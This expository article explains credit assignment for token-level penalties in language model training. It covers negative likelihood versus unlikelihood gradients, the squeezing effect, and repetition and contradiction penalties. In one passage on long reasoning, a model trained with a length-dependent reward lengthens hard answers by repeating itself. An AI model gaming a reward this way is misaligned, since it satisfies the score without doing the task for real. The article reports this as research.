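# Credit assignment for token-level negative feedback in language model training

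## How a penalty on one token changes a language model

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of an output earned a reward or caused a fault. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying things and adjusting to the scores it receives. A language model usually receives one score for its whole output. If a grader marks an answer as wrong, training makes the whole answer less likely, including its good sentences. With token-level negative feedback, a person or a program marks single words or short passages as bad, and training lowers the probability of only those words or passages.

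Since 2019, researchers have used such penalties to reduce repeated words, insults, invented facts, mistranslations, wrong steps in mathematics and stock phrases. A trainer who penalizes "Sydney" in "The capital of Australia is Sydney" means to correct a fact about Australia, but the model could also learn a lexical aversion, avoiding the word "Sydney" even where it is correct. Either way, the word becomes rarer in that sentence, so its frequency there doesn't show whether the model has learned the aversion.

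### Tokens, prefixes and logits

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. To extend a text, it uses the prefix, which is everything before the next position, to compute a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. Current models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) split this computation into two parts. A neural network first turns the prefix into a list of numbers h, called the hidden embedding. A matrix W with one row per token then turns h into logits. The logit of token i is the inner product of its row W_i with h.

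The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. With z_i for the logit of token i,

p_i = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j)

Only the differences between logits matter, since adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the probabilities always sum to one, a training step that lowers one token's probability must raise others, but the penalty doesn't specify which ones.

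The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. The response's log-probability is therefore a sum with one term per token. Lowering the response's probability means lowering terms of this sum, so a penalty on the response amounts to a penalty on every token in it.

### One score, many tokens

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action as the next token. A complete output sampled from the model is a rollout. Its score may come from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between responses. Training with such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An outcome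 reward scores the final result, while a process reward scores the steps leading to it. Most methods convert the score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse than expected an output or token did. Training lowers the probability of outputs or tokens with a negative advantage.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the rewards. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond the Sampled Token*). If two of eight answers are right and score 1, while the other six are wrong and score 0, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a wrong answer gets the same −0.58, whether or not it contributed to the error.

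Zhang calls this crude but workable for short texts. But responses to hard competition problems can run past 30,000 tokens, and an agent that uses tools may take 100 turns. One bad tool call in the third turn can then give dozens of later, correct actions the same penalty. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) separates two steps that GRPO lacks: deciding how much credit each of an agent's actions deserves, and deciding how to spread that credit over the action's tokens.

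*Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) trained dialogue models to stop giving malicious replies and found that almost every word in the penalized sentences became less likely. It argued that in "i shall take my revenge", only the last three words should have become less likely. It left open whether such training could teach a model manners at all.

When credit is assigned to individual tokens, a token can score below its neighbors and still gain probability, because the sign of its total advantage determines whether training makes it more or less likely. *VETTA*, a 2026 paper on training agents that act over several turns, gives an example from a successful run in a simulated household, where the agent must look at a book under a desk lamp. The turn in which the agent picks up the book has an advantage of 2.348. Within that turn, the word "take" receives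 an adjustment of +0.180 and the word "from" receives one of −0.695. The total for "from" is still about 1.65, so training makes it more likely, though less so than the words around it.

### Two losses and their gradients

Training works by gradient descent. The trainer chooses a loss, which is a quantity to make small. A computer then calculates how the loss changes with each number in the model and moves every number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For simplicity, we first treat the logits at one position as if they were the numbers being moved, and call the penalized token k.

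Negative likelihood uses log p_k as the loss. By the softmax formula,

log p_k = z_k − log(sum of exp(z_j))

The derivative with respect to z_k is 1 − p_k, and with respect to any other logit z_i it is −p_i. A descent step of size η subtracts η times these derivatives:

- the logit of the penalized token changes by −η(1 − p_k)
- the logit of every other token i changes by +η p_i

Each bystander thus rises in proportion to the probability it already had.

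Unlikelihood is the alternative that Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed. Its loss is −log(1 − p_k). The chain rule multiplies 1/(1 − p_k) by the derivative of p_k itself, which is p_k(1 − p_k) for the penalized logit and −p_k p_i for another one. The step becomes:

- the logit of the penalized token changes by −η p_k
- the logit of every other token i changes by +η p_k p_i / (1 − p_k)

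Dividing one pair of lines by the other gives the same factor, p_k / (1 − p_k), in both cases. At a single position, the two losses therefore push in the same direction and differ only in strength. They are equally strong when p_k = 1/2.

The two losses differ most when the penalized token is very rare or very likely. On a rare token, negative likelihood pushes with nearly full strength and never stops, because log p has no lower bound. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) point out in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* that this term can outweigh whatever else the training is meant to preserve. Unlikelihood's push weakens toward zero as the token's probability does. On very likely tokens, unlikelihood pushes harder. If a bad phrase contains the word "the" where grammar gives it a probability of 0.99, negative likelihood lowers its logit by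 0.01 per unit step and unlikelihood lowers it by 0.99. When a trainer marks a whole phrase as bad, negative likelihood therefore puts most of the pressure on its surprising words, while unlikelihood puts most of it on the predictable ones.

In reinforcement learning, the policy-gradient update for a sampled token is its advantage times the gradient of log p, as Peng and colleagues write it for GRPO. An advantage of −1 therefore gives the negative likelihood step described above, and −0.58 gives a shorter step in the same direction. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a loss built on p instead of log p, which multiplies every term by an extra p_k but also leaves the direction unchanged. In practice, clipping limits the update once the model has moved far from the version that produced the rollouts, and a second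 term penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model and a frozen reference policy. Zhu and colleagues find that neither changes the basic effect of the update, and that in reasoning tasks trainers often set the KL term close to zero or drop it.

### The capital of Australia

Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.60, Melbourne 0.30, Canberra 0.08 and Perth 0.02 after the prefix "The capital of Australia is". Sydney is wrong, so the trainer applies one negative likelihood step of size 1 to it. Sydney's logit falls by 0.40, while Melbourne's rises by 0.30, Canberra's by 0.08 and Perth's by 0.02. After the softmax, the new probabilities are about 0.44 for Sydney, 0.44 for Melbourne, 0.095 for Canberra and 0.022 for Perth.

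Sydney has given up 0.16. Melbourne, which is just as wrong, received 89 percent of it and Canberra 9 percent.

Sydney can be made rarer without this effect. Cutting Sydney to 0.44 by hand and scaling up the other three probabilities by a common factor gives 0.42 for Melbourne, 0.112 for Canberra and 0.028 for Perth. Canberra then gains twice as much as it does from the gradient step. Proportional scaling keeps the odds between Melbourne and Canberra at 3.75 to 1, while the gradient step raises them to 4.67 to 1. In general, a gradient step multiplies the odds between two unpenalized tokens i and j by exp(η(p_i − p_j)), so the odds always shift further toward the likelier token. Zhang and colleagues build a training method on proportional scaling, which is one of several ways to choose where the freed probability should go.

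| Update | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Negative likelihood on Sydney, 1 step | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.095 | 0.022 |
| Negative likelihood on Sydney, 3 steps | 0.074 | 0.838 | 0.073 | 0.015 |
| Unlikelihood on Sydney, 1 step | 0.362 | 0.517 | 0.099 | 0.023 |
| Unlikelihood on Sydney, 3 steps | 0.170 | 0.719 | 0.092 | 0.020 |
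| Proportional scaling, Sydney set to 0.44 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.112 | 0.028 |
| Negative likelihood on Perth, 1 step | 0.687 | 0.254 | 0.054 | 0.005 |
| Unlikelihood on Perth, 1 step | 0.602 | 0.299 | 0.079 | 0.019 |

Repeating the step makes the problem worse. After three steps of negative likelihood, Sydney's probability is down to 0.07, as intended, but Melbourne's is 0.84 and Canberra's is lower than it was at the start. Lowering Sydney to the same value and scaling the other tokens proportionally would have left Canberra at 0.185. A step of size 1 on the logits is far larger than any in real training, but smaller steps shift probability in the same direction once Melbourne is the most likely token.

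Unlikelihood offers less protection here than its reputation for gentleness suggests. It pushes in the same direction as negative likelihood, so it follows the same path, and after two steps the results are within a thousandth of each other. Its advantage is that its steps shrink as Sydney becomes rare, but by then most of the probability has already moved to Melbourne.

Perth is also a wrong answer, so a trainer might well penalize it. One negative likelihood step on Perth lowers its probability by only about 0.015, but raises Sydney's from 0.60 to 0.69 and cuts Canberra's by a third. An unlikelihood step on Perth hardly changes any of these probabilities, because its update is smaller when the penalized token's probability is low.

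Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They proved for a simple classifier that penalizing an option must lower its probability and raise that of the most likely remaining option. They also found that the effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked and the penalized option is already improbable. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), explains the effect through the denominator of the softmax. A token's probability shrinks if its own logit falls or if the denominator grows, and raising the largest term enlarges the denominator fastest. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in plain softmax regression, without a neural network or text, so the effect comes from the softmax rather than from language.

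Ren and Sutherland also looked for this effect in language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and widens the gap between the better and the worse one. The rejected responses became less likely, as intended, but so did the preferred responses and all the rephrasings the researchers tracked. The probability shifted to the text produced by taking the model's top choice at every position, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data. The penalties fell on whole responses from a fixed collection, and many of these were already improbable for the model, as in the Perth example.

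Zhu and colleagues interpret this redistribution as a mild reranking rather than damage, because the gradient moves probability toward candidates that were already plausible under the model. Penalizing wrong answers alone improved their mathematics models. Peng and colleagues largely reconcile the two views: penalizing the top candidate can flatten the distribution, while penalizing any other candidate shifts probability toward the top one. In the Sydney example, the first step brings Sydney level with Melbourne. After that, Sydney is no longer the top candidate, and each further step concentrates probability on Melbourne.

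The effect of a penalty also depends on which answers it reaches. In reinforcement learning with an answer checker, Melbourne is penalized too whenever the model samples it. Averaged over the model's own samples, a penalty of 1 on every wrong answer changes the four logits by −0.048 for Sydney, −0.024 for Melbourne, +0.074 for Canberra and −0.002 for Perth, at a step size of 1. Only Canberra's logit rises. A list of forbidden words containing only Sydney would not provide this correction, because it would never penalize Melbourne.

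The effect of even the complete penalty depends on the probability the model already gives the correct answer. Canberra's gain is its own probability, 0.08, times the wrong answers' combined probability, 0.92. If Canberra had started at 0.0001, it would have gained almost nothing. *ExPO* (2025) concludes more generally that negative gradients alone work only where the model already gives the correct output a high probability.

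The penalty is far more effective when combined with a correction at the same position. Welleck and colleagues' original method pairs it with ordinary training on the true next token. If the trainer penalizes Sydney with unlikelihood and rewards Canberra in the same step, with equal weight, Canberra's probability rises from 0.08 to 0.29, though Melbourne's still rises to 0.45. This requires someone to supply the right word, which, as Zhang and colleagues observe, an annotator who only marks errors does not do.

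### From one prefix to others

In a real model, the same parameters produce every logit after every prefix. Penalizing "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is" changes those parameters, so it can also change the logits of other tokens and the logits after other prefixes. The explanation so far left this out by treating each logit as if it moved on its own, at one position.

The last layer is enough to see the consequence. Hold the hidden embeddings fixed and let training adjust only the matrix W. A negative likelihood step then moves the row for Sydney by −η(1 − p)h, where h is the hidden embedding of the penalized prefix. Now take another prefix, "The Opera House is in", with hidden embedding h′. The logit of Sydney there changes by

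−η(1 − p) × (h · h′)

where h · h′ is the inner product of the two embeddings. Nothing in this expression asks whether Sydney is the right word after the new prefix. If the two embeddings overlap, Sydney falls in both places. With h · h equal to 1 and h · h′ equal to one half, the step that took 0.40 off Sydney's logit in the capital sentence takes 0.20 off it in the opera sentence. It also adds 0.15 to Melbourne's logit there, and the odds of Sydney against Melbourne drop by 30 percent.

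The two embeddings are likely to overlap somewhat, because both prefixes make Sydney probable and so both embeddings point partly along Sydney's row of W. The amount of overlap in a given model has to be measured, and the value of one half used above is an illustration.

Ren and Sutherland show that, for a whole network, a training step on one input changes the model's predictions on a second input by the product of three factors: how the loss pushes the predictions on the training example, how similar the model's gradients are for the two inputs, and what the model currently predicts for the second input. In their introductory example, training a handwritten-digit classifier on a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the network's gradients for the two are similar. A penalty spreads in the same way with its sign reversed. According to the thesis, it spreads further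 when the squeezing at the penalized position is worse and when the two contexts are more similar.

A penalty on a token in one context also affects contexts that the network represents as similar. If that similarity follows meaning, penalizing "Sydney" as Australia's capital also makes it less likely after "Australia's seat of government is" and leaves sentences about the opera house alone, as intended. If the similarity follows wording, the penalty makes "Sydney" less likely in sentences about the opera house and fails to correct the one about the seat of government. The gradient formula is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the similarities the network learned earlier and on the other examples the trainer mixes in. Training on ordinary text in which "Sydney" is the right word raises its logit again in those contexts.

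Sharing also links different tokens at the same position, because a change in h affects all the logits at once. Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, to which it replies with a single token. They ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that rose most. "No" and "Never" have similar rows in W, so the difference between those rows, which is the direction of the update, retains little of what they share. Other tokens, including ones with the opposite meaning, can align with that direction better than "No" does, an effect that a four-token calculation with independent logits would not predict.

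### Trigger and target

A penalty has a trigger, the text that sets it off, and a target, the tokens whose probability training then lowers. Training acts on the target, but people tend to describe a penalty by its trigger, as in "we penalize wrong capitals".

The text that triggers a penalty often differs from the tokens the penalty targets. For example, a response might correctly explain that Australia chose its capital as a compromise between two rival cities, but then name Sydney as the capital. The trigger is one word, but GRPO targets the whole response, so the correct explanation loses probability along with the error. The reverse mismatch occurs when a grader judges a full sentence to be false and the training code penalizes only its last token. For the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia", this would lower the probability of "Australia" and leave "Sydney" untouched.

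A third possibility is that the trigger only correlates with the fault. A filter that looks for the string "Sydney" in answers about capitals fires on "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney" as readily as on an answer that wrongly names Sydney as the capital. The penalty lands on exactly the token that triggered it, but the sentence is correct, so precise placement helps little when the triggering rule is wrong.

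Prefixes further complicate the choice of which token to penalize, because the penalty always applies to the probability of a token given everything before it. Once the model has written "Australia's largest city is also its capital,", the word "Sydney" follows correctly from a false premise, and the penalty is better placed earlier, at "also". Zhang defines credit in a way that handles such cases in principle. The definition compares the expected reward after the token the model chose with the expected reward after a reference token, with the same situation before each and the model continuing in the same way. The result depends on the reference token and on how the model continues, so a text has no single true assignment of credit. Making this comparison for every token also takes a lot of compute, and most methods use a substitute that takes less.

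### Four checks

To find out whether a penalty taught the intended lesson or a lexical aversion, one has to look beyond the penalized position. Four questions separate the two:

1. Does the word survive where it is legitimate?
2. Does the same fault in other words also decline?
3. What replaces the penalized token?
4. Does unpenalized text stay the same?

Sydney is a legitimate continuation of prefixes such as "The Opera House is in". The most useful prefixes for testing resemble the penalized sentence, but Sydney is a correct answer to them, for example "The largest city in Australia is". If Sydney's probability stays the same after such a prefix but drops in the sentence about the capital, the model has learned something about capitals. A penalty too weak to change anything would also leave the first probability unchanged, so this check is informative only if the probability clearly drops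 where the penalty applied.

The same fault can also appear as "Melbourne" in the same position, or as "Sydney" in sentences the trainer never penalized, such as "Australia's parliament sits in". According to the arithmetic for a single position, a penalty on "Sydney" alone should make the "Melbourne" error more common. A decline in both errors, the hardest of the four results to get by accident, would therefore suggest that the learning generalized through the shared parameters.

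After a penalty on "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the model may write "Canberra" or "Melbourne", or evade the question with "a city in the southeast". The count of "Sydney" is the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires reading the replacement. The replacement also shows whether the correct answer was already likely enough for the model to produce, since a penalty alone cannot supply a word to which the model gives almost no probability.

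To check how training affected unpenalized text, researchers usually compare the original and trained models on ordinary text, using either KL divergence or how well each model predicts the text. These averages catch broad damage, such as a loss of fluency, but miss narrow damage. A model could stop using a word that accounts for one token in 100,000 with almost no effect on the average, so researchers still need to check sentences where the word belongs.

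## Penalizing repeated words

In 2019, language models often got stuck repeating words. Welleck and colleagues prompted one with the start of a Wikipedia passage about a song with lyrics in several languages. The model alternated between "Spanish" and "Italian" a few times, then repeated "Portuguese" until it reached the length limit.

This model was a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words. The researchers gave it 50 words of an article and had it write the next 100 by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. In the continuations, 44 percent of the four-word sequences were duplicates, compared with 0.6 percent in human text.

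Ordinary training raises the log-probability of the word that comes next in a human text. Welleck and colleagues attributed the loops to this training objective. It fits the entire distribution of possible next words, while greedy decoding uses only the top-ranked word. The model also never trains on its own output, so small errors accumulate once it starts generating text. Other researchers had suspected the transformer design or human language itself, and the paper did not rule these out. The model was biased toward repeating words even before any loop began. When it was given human text, its top prediction was one of the previous 128 words 62 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the true next word.

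### Blaming every earlier word

Token-level unlikelihood training uses human text and doesn't require anyone to mark errors. At each position, it applies the unlikelihood loss to every word that has already occurred, except the word that comes next in the text, which it trains on in the ordinary way.

This is a crude way to assign blame. The training passages were 1,536 words long, so after the first few sentences the method penalizes "the", "of" and the comma at almost every position. "The" loses probability wherever the human writer chose another word, even if "the" would have worked just as well.

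A small calculation gives the size of the distortion. Suppose only two words can follow a prefix, one of them has appeared before, and human writers choose that one with probability q. Ordinary training is at its optimum when the model's probability p equals q. With the penalty added at equal weight, the optimum moves to

p = q / (2 − q)

A repeated word that is correct half the time ends up with a probability of one third, and one that is correct one time in ten ends up with about one in twenty. Welleck and colleagues partly intended this reduction, because their model overused frequent words. Its top predictions on the test articles included 11,800 different words, while the articles contained 19,800.

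The sequence-level version is more selective. The model writes its own 100-word continuation, and training penalizes a word only if it belongs to a four-word sequence that has already occurred. This training took 1,500 updates to an already trained model. About half used the penalty, and the rest used the loss from the model's earlier training.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy decoding | The same, beam search | Perplexity |
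|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | |

The narrower penalty did better both with beam search and on perplexity. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at once and returns the most probable. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text. A value of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words.

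Crowd workers who compared pairs of continuations preferred the model with both penalties to the ordinary model 82 percent of the time. They preferred the model with only the token-level penalty to the ordinary model 57 percent of the time, but this could be chance because there were only 30 comparisons. They preferred human text to the best model's text in 64 percent of comparisons.

In an experiment in the paper's appendix, the researchers penalized a random tenth of the words the model had generated, whether or not they were repeats. Repetition under greedy decoding on the validation articles fell from 42.9 to 25.3 percent, compared with 13.0 percent when they penalized actual repeats. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on penalizing the right words. This is likely because the unlikelihood penalty is strongest on tokens to which the model assigns a probability near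 1, and a model in a loop assigns such a probability to every word, so even a random penalty would mostly affect words inside loops.

### When a penalized word gains

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, found another flaw in the token-level version. The bystanders that gain from each penalty include irrelevant words, which have nothing to do with the repetition, and also the other words on the list. A step of size η changes the logit of a listed word j by

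−η p_j × (1 − sum of p_k / (1 − p_k) over the other listed words k)

If one of the other words has a probability above one half, the bracket is negative and word j rises despite its own penalty.

In the song example, with made-up probabilities, "Portuguese" has 0.80 and "Italian" has 0.05, and both have already appeared. The true next word, "German", has 0.10, and "Dutch", which has not appeared, has 0.05. A penalty step of size 1 raises the logit of "Italian" by 0.15 and that of "Dutch" by 0.20.

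Jiang and colleagues analyzed the penalty on its own, but in practice ordinary training runs alongside it. That training lowers both logits by 0.05, leaving net gains of 0.10 and 0.15. With equal weights and one dominant repeat, an irrelevant word like "Dutch" rises only if the repeat's probability exceeds one half, as Welleck and colleagues had already noted. For a listed word like "Italian", the threshold is two thirds. The flaw is therefore confined to positions where the model is already close to looping.

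Their remedy compares each recent word directly with the true next word, using the loss

log(1 + sum of exp(z_k − z_true) over the previous 60 words k)

which leaves all other logits alone. They tested it on GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, in its smallest size. Under greedy decoding, repeated four-token sequences fell from 50.9 percent to 0.8 percent, against 33.9 percent with the token-level penalty, 14.4 percent with both of the older penalties and 1.1 percent in human text. The comparison doesn't isolate the gradient argument, because the new method also shortened the list of penalized words, which the researchers found to matter in its own right.

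### Overused words and contradictions

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the method to chatbots, and one of their penalties replaces the list of earlier words with a measure of overuse. They kept a running count of how often the model used each word and weighted the word's penalty by

p_model × log(p_model / p_human)

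where the two values are the word's share of the model's output and of human text. A word that makes up 2 percent of the output but 1 percent of human text gets a weight of 0.014. A word at 0.02 percent against 0.01 percent is just as overused in relative terms, but its weight is a hundred times smaller. The penalty fades as the model approaches the human rate, so it has a natural stopping point, which a fixed list of forbidden words lacks. But it takes no account of whether the word fits the sentence at hand. Later attempts to remove clichés face the same difficulty.

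The words that account for 40 percent of human usage made up 49.1 percent of the chatbot's output. The strongest penalty reduced their share to 39.9 percent, but perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4. People who compared whole conversations significantly preferred the penalized chatbots to the ordinary one at both penalty strengths tested.

Contradiction is harder to detect than repetition. A program can find a repeated phrase by counting, but "I love running" is a contradiction only if the speaker has said otherwise. Li and colleagues used a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, is unrelated to it or contradicts it. They trained normally on the first two kinds and applied unlikelihood to every word of the contradicting sentences.

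Before this training, contradictions had a perplexity of 12.5, well below the 36.7 of unrelated sentences, probably because contradictions share so many words with the earlier text. Training raised their perplexity to 248.9, while the perplexity of sentences implied by the earlier text rose only from 8.5 to 9.1. In one example from the paper, the change depended on what the speaker had already said. The perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9 after the speaker said they did not like running, but fell from 26.2 to 3.1 after the speaker said they did.

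Lowering the probability of words can teach a model something about contradiction, as long as the penalty depends on the prefix and the training data also contains the same words in consistent use. The penalty lowers the probability of "I" and "running" along with "love", and the consistent examples raise it again. This takes a lot of labeled data, about 110,000 contradicting pairs in this case. The training also had a weaker effect on numbers. Changing "12 years" to "fifteen years" in an otherwise copied sentence raised its perplexity only from 3.1 to 17.6. The tests scored sentences that the researchers supplied, so they did not measure how often the chatbot contradicted itself in its own replies.

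### Loops in long reasoning

According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping eased as models grew and their instruction data improved. It then returned in severe form with reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Looping also occurs in ordinary use. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, looped on none of the prose prompts but on 21 percent of those that asked for structured output.

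Reinforcement learning can also create loops. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics with a reward that depended on length. To encourage more thought on hard problems, they penalized very short wrong answers by up to 10 points and shrank the penalty toward zero as the answer got longer. With enough training, the model lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating itself.

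The researchers responded with a penalty of 0.05 on each token of any 40-token sequence that had already occurred in the response. They then varied how far back the penalty reached by changing the discount factor, which in reinforcement learning sets how much of a later reward or penalty counts toward an earlier token. At a factor of 1, every earlier token receives the full penalty. At 0.999, the penalty halves with about every 693 tokens of distance, and at 0.99, with about every 69.

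With no discount, a token just before a loop of 1,000 penalized tokens receives a total of −50, while a correct answer earns at most 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total cannot fall below −5. The table gives accuracy in percent on four tests, with the correctness reward undiscounted.

| Discount on the repetition penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
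| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 (full reach) | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 0.99 (shortest reach) | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |

When Yeo and colleagues varied how far back a repetition penalty reached, the middle setting did best on three tests, but the shortest reach did worse than full reach on three. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a penalty works best close to the offending tokens. Perhaps the penalty has to reach the point where the model stopped making progress and began to loop, without covering the sound reasoning thousands of tokens earlier. The reward for correctness clearly needed the long reach. When the researchers discounted it at 0.99 as well, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 47.9, below where it had started.

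Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) had earlier found the opposite in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*. They rewarded GPT-2 for avoiding repeated four-token sequences, and one reward for the whole continuation worked better than separate rewards for each token. GPT-2 handles at most 1,024 tokens, whereas Yeo and colleagues allowed responses of up to 14,336, so a shared penalty in the GPT-2 experiment fell on far fewer tokens that weren't part of a repetition.

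The same idea applies to agents, which can repeat actions as well as words. In *DeLoop* (2026), a penalty on each repeated step cut the share of looping runs from 57.3 to 15.0 percent for an agent built on Qwen3-8B. The paper's own method, which uses the repeated actions as a training signal, cut the share to 6.1 percent.

### Repetition under the four checks

Human text often repeats words, so the first check, whether a word survives where it is legitimate, is especially important here. Welleck and colleagues counted how often the model's top prediction was a repeat and how often it was a wrong repeat. The difference gives the correct repeats. With both penalties, wrong repeats fell from 35.2 to 29.3 percent of positions, while correct repeats fell only from 27.5 to 26.6 percent. The distortion in the two-word calculation therefore had little effect in practice. The method of Jiang and colleagues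 reduced repetition too much, with repeats making up 22 percent of the tokens in its continuations, compared with 30 percent in human text.

Mathematical reasoning also needs repetition, for instance to restate a variable. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, combined a reward for length with a penalty on responses that repeat a ten-token sequence too often. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems was 24.5 percent with a limit of ten occurrences and 21.5 percent with a limit of six, compared with 22.2 percent for a model trained without the reward or the penalty. The researchers suspect that the stricter limit penalized valid steps. When they shortened the sequence to six tokens, the penalty flagged ordinary formatting code for formulas. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) addresses this problem with a reward that distinguishes copying relevant evidence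 from copying irrelevant text.

Repetition can also return in another form, which the second check is meant to detect. Li and colleagues penalized a chatbot for copying phrases from the encyclopedia text it was given. The share of its four-word sequences copied from that text fell from 44.1 to 22.9 percent, but repetition within its own replies rose from 1.4 to 3.7 percent.

Welleck and colleagues' sample continuations contain a milder case. The ordinary model wrote sentence after sentence saying that a basketball player "was named" to some team on some date. The penalized model varied the dates and honors but kept the sentence pattern, which a count of exact repeats barely detects.

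The words that replaced the penalized ones depended on how aggressive the training was. Jiang and colleagues found that, at ten times their chosen learning rate, the older penalties turned Wikipedia prose into strings of unrelated words, such as "blind" or "chin" several times in a row. The chatbot with the strongest penalty on overused words shifted mostly to medium-frequency words, which rose from 28.2 to 33.9 percent of its output, compared with 30 percent in human text. The rarest words stayed at 7.3 percent, compared with 10 percent in human text. Rewarding novelty directly worked even worse. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for each distinct ten-token sequence, it produced random characters and irrelevant formula symbols, and its accuracy dropped.

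Whether the penalty worsens predictions of unpenalized text depends on the baseline. Welleck and colleagues also applied their sequence-level penalty to a medium-sized GPT-2, and its perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 20.75 to 18.49 while repetition fell from 50.6 to 4.2 percent. But ordinary training on the same articles, without any penalty, lowered perplexity much further, to 15.82.

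## Penalizing insults and invented facts

Insults and invented facts are harder to detect than repetition. Trainers need an annotator or a classifier to find them, and either one usually marks the bad words without supplying replacements.

Zhang and colleagues started from finished models with one known fault and tried to remove it while changing as little else as possible. Their method, Targeted Negative Training, specifies where the probability taken from a penalized token should go.

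### What the older losses leave open

Negative likelihood and unlikelihood both depend only on the probability of the penalized token. If "Sydney" is penalized as an answer to "What is the capital of Australia?", either loss gives the same value to a model that always answers "Canberra" and to one that always answers "Melbourne". The losses therefore don't determine the final distribution, which depends on the path gradient descent takes.

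Trainers usually add ordinary training on the unmarked tokens of the same output. Without it, the models in these experiments produced only gibberish after a few steps. But this added training still doesn't give the model a target for the marked position.

### Zero out and renormalize

Zhang and colleagues first defined the result they wanted. Among all distributions that give the unwanted tokens zero probability, it is the one closest to the original model's distribution. They measured closeness by the KL divergence of the new distribution q from the original p:

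KL(q ‖ p) = sum of q_i log(q_i / p_i)

If q and p were swapped, the formula would divide by zero at every forbidden token, and the divergence would be infinite for every candidate.

The solution takes two lines. Let Z be the total probability that the original model gives to the acceptable tokens. Define p* as p_i / Z for each acceptable token and zero for the others. Since p_i equals Z times p*_i wherever q is above zero,

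KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p*) − log Z

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p*. So we get the closest permitted distribution by setting the probabilities of unwanted tokens to zero and dividing the rest by their sum. Zhang and colleagues call this a minimal targeted update. The result is the original distribution conditioned on the token being acceptable.

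In the Sydney example, the acceptable tokens sum to 0.40 if the annotator has marked only Sydney.

| Update | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Negative likelihood on Sydney, 5 steps | 0.002 | 0.979 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Minimal targeted update, Sydney marked | 0 | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Minimal targeted update, Sydney and Melbourne marked | 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

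Canberra's probability rises far more than under negative likelihood, but the model is still wrong 80 percent of the time. The update preserves the model's other errors along with the rest of its behavior, and Melbourne's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that similar bad words can become more common if nobody marked them.

Another round of marking fixes this. The updated model answers "Melbourne", the annotator marks that too, and Canberra rises to 0.80. Marking Melbourne before Sydney would give the same result, so trainers can add new complaints as they come up. Training on good examples generally lacks this property, because trainers can't tell from one good example how much probability it should have, whereas a forbidden token should always have zero.

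### Training toward the target

Zhang and colleagues generate outputs for the task with the original model and then mark the bad tokens. The target at each marked token is the original model's distribution with that token removed, and at every other position it is the original distribution unchanged. They then train a copy of the model to match these targets, which the frozen original computes. Training requires a second model in memory and an extra pass at each step, but the finished model needs no extra memory or computation when in use.

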